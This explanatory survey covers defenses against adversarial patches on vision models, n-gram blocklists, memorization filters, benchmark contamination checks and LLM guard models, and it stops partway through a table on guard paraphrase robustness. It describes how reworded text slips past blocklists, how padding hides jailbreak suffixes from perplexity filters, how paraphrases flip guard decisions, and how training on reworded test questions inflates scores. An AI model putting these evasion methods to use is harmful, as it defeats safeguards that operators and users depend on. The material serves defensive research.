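An attacker who only wanted to hide a person from a model protected by SAC would still do better with an ordinary patch. The protected model scored 48.8 against T-SEA, an ordinary patch, and 73.5 against GNAP, a natural-looking one. For all six defenses that Zheng and colleagues tested this way, the lowest score came from an ordinary patch. A natural-looking patch is more useful to an attacker who also has to avoid being noticed by people.

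Researchers had often attributed defenses' trouble with natural-looking patches to the patches' fine detail, which was supposed to blend in better with the surroundings. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking and ordinary patches. But by a standard measure of distance between sets of images, the ordinary patches were close to one another and the natural-looking ones were farther from them. They conclude that the defenses fail on patches unlike those they were trained on. This conclusion rests on only five attacks, but if it is right, training on more varied patches should help.

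#### Training on more kinds of patches

Zheng and colleagues retrained three patch detectors on their large collection, leaving out two attacks, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt. These are the average precision scores before and after retraining.

| Attack | SAC | Adyolo | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 51.8 → 71.6 | 66.6 → 72.5 | 83.6 → 86.3 |
| GNAP (natural-looking) | 70.0 → 76.9 | 72.9 → 78.5 | 79.0 → 85.4 |
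| DM-NAP (natural-looking) | 68.5 → 76.5 | 69.3 → 76.8 | 71.4 → 85.7 |
| AdvCloak (left out) | 4.2 → 71.3 | 18.3 → 22.4 | 52.2 → 73.2 |
| AdvTshirt (left out) | 34.3 → 64.5 | 8.2 → 37.5 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

Retraining helped even against the attacks left out of it, which is better than retraining often does. But the improvement was uneven, and with Adyolo the model could still barely detect people carrying an AdvCloak patch. Zheng and colleagues report an average gain of 15.09 points across 21 results, but the average falls to 12.5 without SAC's 67-point gain against AdvCloak. Two held-out attacks are also weak evidence of how a detector would handle a new one.

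Variety in the training data probably explains much of the success. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) trained each patch detector on a single patch and tested it on nine others. The best design was about 99% accurate on the patch it was trained on, but no design averaged more than 80% on new patches in one image collection or 77% in a second. A developer who tested only on familiar patches would have picked the wrong detector, because a different design did best on new ones. For that design, average accuracy on one collection ranged from 73% to 86%, depending on the training patch.

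#### Patches made to evade the defense

The results so far come from attackers who ignored the defense. When Zheng and colleagues adapted the patches to each defense, SAC was easy to bypass. So was LGS, because smoother patches could still fool the model. Jedi and Zmask held up better. A patch with lower entropy, or one that causes less activity in the network, is also less effective, so the attacker has to weaken the patch to hide it. This is the best reason to prefer a signal close to the underlying property, even though Jedi and Zmask scored poorly on the ordinary tests.

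PAD was barely affected, and DIFFender did better than NutNet. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to PAD's complexity and DIFFender's randomness, which make it hard to work out how to improve a patch. That is weaker evidence, because an effective patch could exist even if the search fails to find it. In Tramèr and Boneh's digit experiments, a model looked robust for a similar reason until a different kind of search succeeded. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, and in tests with printed patches it tended to mistake people for patches.

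### Covering every part of the image

A defender who doesn't try to recognize patches needs no proxy for them. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) blacks out one square of the image at a time. If the squares, called masks, are large enough and close enough together, at least one covers the whole patch wherever the attacker puts it.

Suppose the patch is p pixels wide and each mask starts s pixels after the previous one. The masks then have to be at least

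p + s − 1

pixels wide. For a patch 5 pixels wide and masks that start every 5 pixels, that is 9 pixels. The first mask covers pixels 0 to 8, so it hides any patch that starts at pixels 0 to 4. A patch that starts at pixel 5 sticks out, but the next mask starts there and hides it. The same rule applies vertically.

The harder problem is knowing which masked image's label to trust. Suppose a photograph of a dog carries a patch that makes the classifier report a cat. With 36 masks, the classifier might label 34 of the masked images "cat", one "fox", and the one whose mask covers the patch "dog". A majority vote returns "cat". Trusting the label that differs from the rest doesn't work either, because two labels differ here, and with another patch most labels might be correct and the odd one wrong.

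PatchCleanser settles this with a second round of masks:

1. Apply each mask alone and record the classifier's label. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority. Keep it in place and add every mask in the set as a second one. If all the resulting labels agree, return that label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

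In the example, the mask that gave "fox" does not cover the patch. When one of the second masks covers it, the label changes to "dog", so the defense discards "fox". The mask that gave "dog" already covers the patch, so a second mask only hides more of an ordinary photograph of a dog. If the classifier still outputs "dog" with every second mask, the defense returns "dog".

#### Why the label cannot change

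Call the clean image x, its correct label y, the classifier f and the set of masks M. Write x ⊙ m for the image with mask m applied. Besides a mask set that covers every possible patch, the certificate requires that

f(x ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂) = y for every m₁ and m₂ in M

The classifier must label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. The two masks can be the same, so it must also label the image correctly under each mask alone.

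The proof depends on the fact that a mask covering the patch hides everything the attacker changed, so the masked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask.

- **Step 1.** Some mask covers the patch, and the label under that mask is y. If all the labels agree, they must all be y.
- **Step 2.** Whichever mask came first, one of the second masks covers the patch, and the label under that pair is y. If all the labels for that first mask agree, they must all be y.
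- **Step 3.** Suppose the majority label is wrong. The mask that covers the patch gives y, so it is in the minority and step 2 has tested it. With the patch hidden, every second mask also gives y, so step 2 would have returned y. The defense can therefore never reach step 3 with a wrong majority.

The proof makes no assumption about what the patch looks like or how much the attacker knows. It also works for any classifier, because it uses only the labels. An image that fails the test isn't necessarily vulnerable, so the share of test images that pass, called the certified accuracy, is a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

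On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier defense they tested. Accuracy without an attack was 83.9%, less than a percentage point below the same classifier with no defense. About 22% of images therefore get the right label without an attack but have no guarantee of getting it under a patch attack.

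The defense takes about 0.67 seconds per image with 36 masks. Using fewer masks cuts this to 0.08 seconds, but each mask must then be larger to leave no gaps, and certified accuracy falls to 44.3%.

### When a mask hides what matters

The certificate assumes that the classifier can still recognize an image when any two regions are masked. That is often true for a dog but not for a speed-limit sign, where a few digits in the middle carry most of the information. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. With an ordinarily trained classifier, PatchCleanser certified at most 4.8% of the images.

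The patch covered 2.4% of the image, which is 5 by 5 pixels in an image of 32 by 32. On a sign 60 cm wide that filled the image, this would be a sticker about 9 cm across. The masks were 9 pixels wide and formed a grid of six by six. Each of the 36 masks can be used alone or with any of the 35 others, so an image has to pass

36 + (36 × 35) / 2 = 666

checks, and a single wrong label is enough to lose the certificate.

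For the smaller of the two classifiers in the study, a mask at the border caused about 3% of signs to be misread. Each of the four masks at the center raised the error to between 50% and 59%, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look much the same with the digits hidden. Those four masks appear in 138 of the 666 checks, and none of the 651 speed-limit images passed all 666. The masks were meant to make an attacker's patch irrelevant, but the central ones caused misreadings themselves.

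Saxena and colleagues kept the defense unchanged and retrained the classifier on signs covered by random pairs of the same masks. Half of the time, they drew the first mask from the middle of the grid. The proof holds for any classifier, so it still holds after retraining, which only changes how many images pass.

| Classifier and training | Clean images, no defense | Clean images, with defense | Certified | Patched images, no defense | Patched images, with defense |
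|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, on masked signs | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, on masked signs | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

Certified accuracy for the larger network, ResNet-50, rose from 4.8% to 60.0%. The full defense is still 5.5 points less accurate on clean signs than an undefended ResNet-50, which is a large loss if attacks are rare.

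The patches in the last two columns targeted the undefended classifier, so they are a weak test of the defense. But the table still bounds the defended classifier's accuracy against the worst patch within the limits. For the ordinary ResNet-50, that accuracy is at least 4.8%, which the proof guarantees, and at most 74.6%, because one attack has already lowered it that far. After training on masked signs, it is between 60.0% and 85.7%. The training raised both ends of the range and more than halved its width.

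Such training can't help if a mask hides everything that distinguishes a 30 sign from a 50 sign, because the classifier would see the same image in both cases and could label only one of them correctly. The gains show that many masked signs still contained useful evidence. Some of it may be the visible edges of the digits, and some may be a new proxy, such as a background that happens to be common for one class in this dataset. The certificate would be valid either way, but a classifier that relied on backgrounds might do worse on other roads.

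### Faster masking, and images that already carry a patch

Two later defenses change the masking procedure. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses only one round of masks, arranged so that several, usually six, cover each possible patch position. If the labels disagree and one label appears exactly six times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one. Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a 2% patch, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

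PatchCleanser's figure is better supported than CertMask's. CertMask's four theorems concern how many masks it takes to cover every patch position. They don't prove that the final label can't change, and coverage alone doesn't guarantee it. Suppose there are 100 masks, and the six that cover the patch give the correct label. If one other mask also gives the correct label and the remaining 93 all give the same wrong one, no label appears exactly six times, and CertMask returns the wrong label. A real patch might never produce this pattern, but a certificate has to rule it out, as PatchCleanser's second round of masks does.

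CertMask may not be faster either. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number, but CertMask needs many more masks because they are smaller and overlap more. For the setting behind the 75.5% figure, the CertMask paper's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser with 36 masks needs 36 predictions when they all agree and at most 666 when they don't.

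*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. PatchCleanser's certificate applies to a clean image whose correct label is known. A developer can use it to estimate how often the defense will work, but an operator who receives a new image doesn't know its correct label or whether it is clean.

The obvious solution, running the same checks and comparing the results with the classifier's label for the unmasked image, fails whenever a patch has fooled the classifier. The mask that covers the patch restores the correct label, which differs from the unmasked image's label, so the image never gets a certificate.

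MRCert therefore has a separate test for images that seem to carry a patch. It searches for one mask under which the label stays the same no matter which three further masks it adds. Zhou and colleagues prove that if such a mask exists, MRCert would have returned the same label for the unpatched image. That label could still be wrong, because the guarantee doesn't cover the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

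They compared MRCert with PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, on ImageNet. The patches were 16 or 32 pixels wide in images 224 pixels wide.

| Result | PatchCURE, 16 pixels | MRCert, 16 pixels | PatchCURE, 32 pixels | MRCert, 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images labeled correctly | 81.6% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 81.3% |
| Clean images certified | 63.5% | 57.8% | 53.4% | 39.5% |
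| Patched images labeled correctly | 67.6% | 62.4% | 62.2% | 49.0% |
| Misclassified patched images recovered with a certificate | 0% | 35.1% | 0% | 24.8% |

PatchCURE is the better choice for an operator who only wants the right label as often as possible, since it did better in the first three rows. MRCert is more useful if the system can act on the certificate, for example by proceeding automatically when there is one and asking a person when there isn't. Its guarantee depends on the image having at most one patch of the stated size, which the operator can't check from the image.

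### What a certificate leaves out

If the patch is larger than the developer assumed, no mask may cover it, and the guarantee no longer applies. Developers can allow for larger patches, but they can then certify fewer images. Xiang and colleagues certified 46.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 8% of the image, and 20.5% against one covering a quarter. Even when they assumed a patch with four times its real area, accuracy without an attack barely changed and certified accuracy fell only gradually, so a developer who is unsure of the size should assume a larger patch.

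The shape and number of patches also matter. On a sample of 500 images, certified accuracy was 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the image, but 49.8% when the attacker could choose any rectangle of that area. It was 45.8% against two separate 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% square.

Certifying an image against two patches also takes many more checks, because the model must label it correctly under every combination of four masks. With a grid of 36 masks, that is 82,251 checks instead of 666. Zhou and colleagues found that PatchCURE could not certify any ImageNet-sized image against two patches 48 pixels wide.

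Eykholt and colleagues put several stickers on one sign, so a certificate for a single small patch would not have covered one of the best-known attacks of this kind. Other physical attacks don't use a patch at all. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists some that use projected light or shadows, which can fall across a whole sign.

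Defenses without a certificate often score higher than certified ones against the attacks that researchers try. Zheng and colleagues included two certified defenses for object-detection models, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, in a test with T-SEA patches. These are the average precision scores for one of the protected models.

| Defense | One patch | Two patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 29.8 |
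| NutNet | 87.4 | 84.0 |
| NAPGuard | 87.4 | 85.2 |
| PAD | 86.6 | 80.2 |
| ObjectSeeker (certified) | 69.2 | 68.9 |
| DetectorGuard (certified) | 68.5 | 68.3 |
| SAC | 61.9 | 58.5 |

If attackers will mostly reuse published patches, NutNet or NAPGuard is the better choice by a wide margin. But these scores come from one attack that didn't try to evade the defense, and a different patch could do much better. A certified defense also scores above its guaranteed minimum on an attack like this, so ObjectSeeker guarantees less than 69.2. Its certificate does guarantee a minimum score against any patch within the assumed limits, and none of the higher-scoring defenses has such a guarantee.

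An operator can combine a patch detector with PatchCleanser, but the proof holds only if the masks come first and the detector then cleans each masked image. PatchCleanser works with any classifier, and a patch detector followed by a classifier counts as one, provided it always gives the same output for the same image. The developer only has to repeat the 666 checks with the combined system. If the detector comes first, a sticker can affect what the detector erases elsewhere in the image, so masking the sticker no longer restores the clean image and the certificate no longer holds. Masking first is slower because the detector has to process every masked image. At SAC's speed of 44 milliseconds per image, 36 masks would add about 1.6 seconds, and at PAD's speed, about 18 minutes.

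## String blocklists and reworded text

A masking defense can rely on a sticker being small, but text has no such limit, because an attacker can change every word of a message and keep its meaning. Many text filters still use exact wording as a proxy for content. A blocklist, for example, holds strings that somebody has already judged harmful, private or copied, and flags any text that contains one of them.

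Exact matching, the simplest version, compares a whole text with each blocklist entry, so changing a single character defeats it. A more robust version looks for matching n-grams (runs of n consecutive words), so it can catch a copied passage inside a longer text.

### How many words an attacker has to change

A text of L words contains L − n + 1 runs of n words. Suppose a museum wants to stop this 20-word notice from leaking:

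"The museum will close its east wing in March so that workers can repair the roof before summer visitors arrive."

With n = 10, the blocklist contains the notice's eleven 10-word runs. If someone changes the 4th word from "close" to "shut" and the 14th from "repair" to "fix", the longest unchanged stretch is the nine words between them, so the new text contains none of the blocked runs. The meaning is the same, and 90% of the words are unchanged.

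One replacement would not have been enough, because the first ten words and the last ten don't overlap. In general, an attacker has to change at least one word in every block of n consecutive words, and changing every nth word always works.

| Length of run | Runs in the notice | Replacements needed | Words left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 18 | 6 | 70% |
| 5 words | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| 10 words | 11 | 2 | 90% |
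| 13 words | 8 | 1 | 95% |

Shorter runs of words are harder to break up but cause more false alarms, since a run like "so that workers" appears in many unrelated texts. An n-gram blocklist is a monotone detector for text added before or after the notice, meaning that such additions can't remove a match. But inserting a word inside a run breaks the match, as does replacing one.

### Bloom filters

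A Bloom filter can store a blocklist of billions of runs compactly, as a row of bits that all start at 0. To add a run, a program applies several hash functions, each of which converts the run into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a run, the program looks at the same positions. If any bit is 0, the run is not on the list. If all are 1, it probably is. The filter never misses a listed run, but it sometimes reports an unlisted one because other entries have set all of its bits to 1.

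For N runs and a false alarm rate of p per check, the number of bits needed is

m = −N ln(p) / (ln 2)²

At p = 1%, this comes to 9.6 bits per run, however long the runs are. A 1% false-positive rate is too high for a detector that rejects a text after a single match. A text of 50 words has 41 runs of ten words, so the filter would flag about 34% of harmless texts. Lowering p to one in a million reduces that share to 0.004% but takes three times the memory.

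### A filter that blocked exact copies

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which can expose private information or raise copyright problems. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces MemFree, a filter designed to prevent such copying. Each time the model proposes a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a 10-token run from the training data. If so, MemFree blocks it and the model picks another.

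They tested the Bloom filter on GPT-Neo models trained on an 800-gigabyte text collection called the Pile. The filter held only runs that occur at least ten times in the collection, because models mostly memorize repeated text. It took up 1.6 gigabytes, while a filter holding every run would take up 40.5. Given the openings of passages from the Pile, the largest model continued more than 12,000 of them exactly without the filter and only four with it, all of which were too rare to be in the filter.

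However, the model still produced close copies, some with a misspelling, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and". This happened without an attacker. When the filter ruled out a token, the model used a likely alternative and often returned to the memorized passage, until the next token would have completed another listed run. The filter caused the same kind of replacements that the person made when rewording the museum notice. Most outputs needed fewer than five changes in 50 tokens.

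Ippolito and colleagues used BLEU to count close copies. BLEU is a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how many of an output's runs of one to four words also occur in the original. They counted an output as memorized if it scored above 0.75, a threshold they chose by reading examples. Without the filter, this method found up to twice as many memorized passages as exact matching did. A filter that blocks only exact copies would have let the additional passages through.

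The factor of two depends on the threshold. Ippolito and colleagues found unmistakable copying in every output they examined that scored above 0.75, and in some that scored lower, but they caution that people might disagree about some cases.

MemFree could also block legitimate text. In one set of US bills, 88.6% of the reference summaries contained at least one blocked run of text, often the official name of a law, so a model with the filter could not have written those summaries word for word.

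### Copilot, and what later work found

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has an optional filter of this kind. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the filter blocked suggestions of at least 150 characters that matched public code, ignoring whitespace. Ippolito and colleagues found that it withheld a well-known function when the prompt was unaltered. When they changed the names or formatting in the prompt, the model used the changes in its output too, and the filter let the function through. Even some unaltered prompts produced near copies with small errors or different whitespace.

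GitHub's current documentation still describes a comparison over about 150 characters, now against an index of public repositories. Depending on the user's settings, Copilot either discards a match or shows where the code came from. The documentation gives no detection rate for renamed or rewritten code, so it doesn't show whether the weakness remains.

Programmers who sued over Copilot alleged that it sometimes produced "essentially verbatim" copies of their code without attribution. Judge Miller's opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026) upheld the dismissal of one of their claims because the relevant law prohibits removing copyright information from existing copies, and Copilot creates new works that never contained it. The decision did not depend on how well Copilot's filter works.

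In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on how often models produce near copies. They gave models 50 tokens of a training passage and estimated the probability that the models would produce the next 50. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%. For one model and a sample of Wikipedia articles, 1.42% of passages were extractable as exact copies. Allowing up to five tokens to differ raised the figure by about 80%, to 2.57%. Both rates stayed near zero on articles written after the model's training, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

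The gap was also large for *The Great Gatsby*. With the largest Llama 2 model, 1,606 passages of 50 tokens were extractable only when near copies counted. For 1,289 of them, an exact copy had zero probability under the sampling method used. A filter for exact copies would never have flagged these 1,289, although the model could reproduce them almost word for word. Typical differences included spacing around punctuation.

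### Test questions in training data

Developers also use string matching to keep test questions out of training data, since a model that has seen the questions may score well without having the ability the test measures. Reworded questions can get into the data without an attacker, because websites restate them and developers increasingly train on text that other models generated.

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues used a language model to reword test questions and then trained other models on the reworded versions.

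| Test | Model | Original score | After training on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

These gains are larger than accidental contamination would usually cause, because the models trained on rewordings of the whole test and, in the MMLU experiment, went through the rewordings 16 times. But in Yang and colleagues' detection tests, searching for matching 10-word runs detected none of the reworded questions. It also flagged unrelated multiple-choice questions that happened to have the same answer options.

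Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in real training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, they searched the data behind the open model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", which are differently worded examples that teach a model how to solve a test question. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a programming test, and for about 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a harder programming test. They then tried removal methods published by several developers. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones, and all the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

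These figures are low partly because the definition is broad. Two programmers can solve the same task independently and share almost no text. But such examples can still distort a test. Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on data that included synthetic duplicates of half the questions in a reasoning test, at about the rate they had estimated for real data. The models' accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 percentage points higher than after training on clean data.

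Developers still rely on n-grams to detect contamination. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for matching 8-grams. It calls contamination rare, with at most 0.026% of documents affected in any dataset, but acknowledges that the search cannot find paraphrased or translated questions. The 0.026% therefore measures only near-exact copying, and the contamination rate could be much higher.

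Removing repeated passages from training data has a similar limit. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that this reduced memorized output about tenfold, but *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) shows that models also memorize from inexact copies. Its experiments planted ten copies of a passage in the training data and measured how well an outsider could tell that the model had trained on it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.90 for identical copies and 0.87 for copies with four tokens replaced. Four well-spaced replacements were enough to hide the copies from a search for repeated runs of 50 tokens.

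### Four repairs

#### Normalizing characters and formatting

The easiest repair is to convert every text to a standard form before matching. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training dataset, gives a typical procedure. The procedure converts equivalent Unicode characters to one form, changes capitals to lowercase, splits the text into tokens and removes common words such as "the". It then looks for matching runs of 13 tokens.

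Normalizing text before matching it against a blocklist catches changes in capitalization and many changes in formatting. In one of Ippolito and colleagues' tests, a version of GPT-3 given prompts in all capitals closely reproduced 13 of 42 software licenses, also in capitals. A case-sensitive filter would miss those copies, but one that first converts text to lowercase could catch them. Normalization doesn't catch synonyms, paraphrases or translations, and standard Unicode normalization leaves some look-alike letters from different alphabets distinct.

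Normalization usually adds few false alarms, because capitals and spacing rarely affect meaning. Removing common words is riskier, because if the list includes "not", a statement and its negation become identical. Developers also have to test that normalization works. Copilot's filter was supposed to ignore whitespace, yet some copies that differed in whitespace got through, possibly because the model had replaced tabs with spaces.

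#### Approximate matching

A filter can also match text that differs slightly from a blocked string. One common measure of difference is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The reworded museum notice is two word substitutions away from the original, so a filter that allows two word edits catches it.

The filter has to calculate this distance because listing every variant in advance is impractical. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with at most two substitutions.

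Another measure is the overlap between two sets of runs, which is the number they share divided by the number that appear in either. The two versions of the notice share 12 of 24 distinct three-word runs, an overlap of 0.5. They share 17 of 21 distinct single words, an overlap of 0.81. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 would therefore catch the variant only if it compared single words. But comparing single words ignores their order, so the filter can also match texts that use the same words to say something else.

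Approximate matching catches misspellings and scattered synonyms but misses thorough paraphrases and translations. Allowing more edits catches more variants but also causes more false alarms, some of which are unavoidable. The denial "The museum will not close its east wing", with the rest of the notice unchanged, is one edit from the original, and the reworded notice is two edits away, so any limit that catches the rewording also flags the denial.

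#### Comparing embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces for a text, such that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. A filter can compare two embeddings, u and v, by their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The filter reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

Yang and colleagues compared this with n-gram matching on three MMLU subjects. For each subject and type of rewording, they used 100 matching pairs of questions and 100 random pairs. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three subjects. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

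| Method | Exact copies | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of ten | 0.82–1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, first model | 0.98–1.00 | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.94–1.00 | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Embeddings, then a language model | 1.00 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |

Embeddings can catch paraphrases that share few words with the original, but the results depend heavily on the embedding model and the subject. One model missed almost all translations. A multilingual model handled them but scored only 0.11 on reworded history questions.

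False alarms are a bigger problem than with the other repairs because embeddings also respond to topic, so two different algebra questions can have very similar embeddings. Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 might suit algebra but would miss reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would produce many false alarms in algebra. In Spiesberger and colleagues' search, only 60% to 85% of pairs with similarity above 0.8 were real duplicates. Training on close matches that were not duplicates brought no clear gain in test scores, so topical similarity was only a proxy for contamination.

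The last row of the table shows a way to reduce these errors. Embeddings select the most similar candidates, and a language model then compares each one with the original. This is easier than the task of a guard model, which has to judge a text without an original for comparison.

The first step also keeps false alarms manageable. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP question, and their language model wrongly labeled up to 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates. If it checked all 10,000 examples at that rate, it would raise about 550 false alarms to find at most four duplicates. But a duplicate that the embeddings fail to select never reaches the language model.

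#### Checking against a store of known text

A store of known texts changes what a filter compares new texts with, while the other repairs change how it compares them. An operator can keep the full text of known items, such as public code, confidential documents or harmful outputs that a model has already produced, and search it for matches to each new text. Copilot, for example, has an index of public repositories. Unlike a Bloom filter, a store can identify the source of a match, and Copilot's reports link to the matching files and include any license it finds.

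A store that uses exact matching catches only copies, but one that compares embeddings can also catch paraphrases. Both miss text that resembles no stored item, including newly written harmful text. The store can also be out of date or incomplete. For example, GitHub refreshes its index every few months and leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere.

Using a larger store or dividing a text into more segments catches more but also raises more false alarms. Even a correct match doesn't prove that a model memorized the text, since some passages are predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore sets its threshold using similar text that the model never trained on. A developer can do the same for a filter by running it on text known to be independent of the store and measuring how often it reports a match.

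### Where exact lists are the right tool

Exact matching works well when changing the string also destroys the property the defender wants to block. A leaked password with one character changed no longer opens the account, and a payment to an altered account number doesn't reach the same person. In these cases the string is not a proxy. An attacker may still disguise the string, for example by adding spaces that the recipient can remove, so normalizing text before matching remains useful.

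Exact lists miss paraphrases, but they are still useful against known items that people copy without trying to hide them. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a search system for very large text collections, found many test questions in web data, and most of the contaminated entries included both the exact question and its answer. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a logic test, in one of Olmo 3's training datasets. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed the dataset.

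Exact-match checks are fast. Ippolito and colleagues' Bloom filter took about 50 milliseconds for 10,000 lookups on one processor core. An operator can therefore check every input against the list and use slower methods on the inputs it doesn't flag.

Exact lists also make decisions easy to audit. If the operator keeps the original entries, a reviewer can see which one caused a flag, who added it and why, and can delete it if it was a mistake. A Bloom filter alone doesn't allow this, because it cannot identify the matching entry, and clearing that entry's bits could erase others. The operator can use the Bloom filter for speed and look up each match in the full list, which also removes the false alarms the filter causes.

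## Guard models trained to judge meaning

A blocklist matches specific wording, so a thorough rewording gets past it. Developers train a guard model on labeled examples to score a whole text for harm, hoping that texts with the same meaning will get similar scores. Whether this works depends on the training examples and on whether the text contains enough information to judge harm.

### Filters for improbable text

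A cheaper kind of filter needs no examples of harm. Some jailbreaks come from an automated search that appends tokens to a harmful request until the model complies, and the appended tokens often look like gibberish. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, describe perplexity filters as looking for unusual token distributions. Perplexity is low when a language model gives each token of a text a high probability. For a text of L tokens,

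perplexity = exp( −(1/L) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability of each token given the ones before it.

Suppose each token of a 20-token harmful request has a probability of 1/20, so the request's perplexity is 20. A search then appends 20 tokens with a probability of 1/10,000 each, which raises the perplexity of the whole prompt to 447. A filter with a threshold of 100 blocks this prompt. It would pass the original request, and also a fluent rewording with a perplexity of around 20, because it measures how improbable the text is and not whether it is harmful.

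Padding can also get an attack past a perplexity filter that averages over the whole text. Adding 180 ordinary tokens to the gibberish attack would lower its perplexity to about 35. Scoring the text in segments would prevent this, but it wouldn't help against fluent attacks.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* that a search aimed only at making the attack succeed produces improbable prompts, which are easy to detect. An attacker who knows that a filter flags improbable prompts can search for prompts that are also probable. The filter is still useful against attackers who don't do this, but it can wrongly flag harmless text that is unusual, such as product codes or text in a language that was rare in its model's training data.

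### Training a guard and setting its threshold

Developers usually build a guard that responds to content by fine-tuning an existing language model on texts labeled harmful or harmless. In one common design, they put each text into a template that describes the task and train the model to predict the correct label as the next token. The probability of the "harmful" label is the score. In another design, a small added layer computes the score from the model's internal values.

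The developer then chooses a threshold by running the guard on harmless conversations. With 100,000 conversations and a target false alarm rate of 0.1%, the developer sets the threshold just below the 100th-highest score. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had to set thresholds for two guards, so they tried many pairs and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. Refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer user chats and by at most 5 points on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The false alarm rate on single questions from users could be at most 5%.

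A guard trained this way can still learn a proxy. The earlier tests show that some guards do, since those guards flag harmless prompts for containing trigger words. Paraphrasing is a broader test because it changes many surface features at once.

### Paraphrases that change the decision

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open guard models that screen other models' responses. Unlike the scores used so far, a score of 1 here means safe, and anything below 0.5 counts as unsafe. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. Both responses are refusals, and the word "unsafe" may have lowered the second score.

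Pinneri and Louizos started from responses to prompts in ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic statements. They instructed a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to paraphrase each response while keeping its meaning and tone. The same model then judged whether each paraphrase had the same meaning as the original, and they discarded those it rejected.

The judge was not very reliable. On 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity, 64% of the pairs it accepted were equivalent, and it found 57% of the equivalent pairs. Its precision exceeded 90% only when limited to its most confident answers, which included less than 7% of the equivalent pairs. It probably did better on the paraphrases, because most of those were equivalent by design, while about a quarter of the rated pairs were equivalent. Still, some published examples change the meaning. One pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent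 any unauthorized access", which allows authorized people in, so a guard that scores the two differently isn't necessarily wrong.

The label flip rate is the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite label. Pinneri and Louizos report it separately for three ranges of the original score.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0–0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25–0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75–1) |
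|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3, 1B | 75.00% | 76.92% | 0.80% |
| LLaMA Guard 3, 8B | 50.00% | 83.33% | 0.25% |
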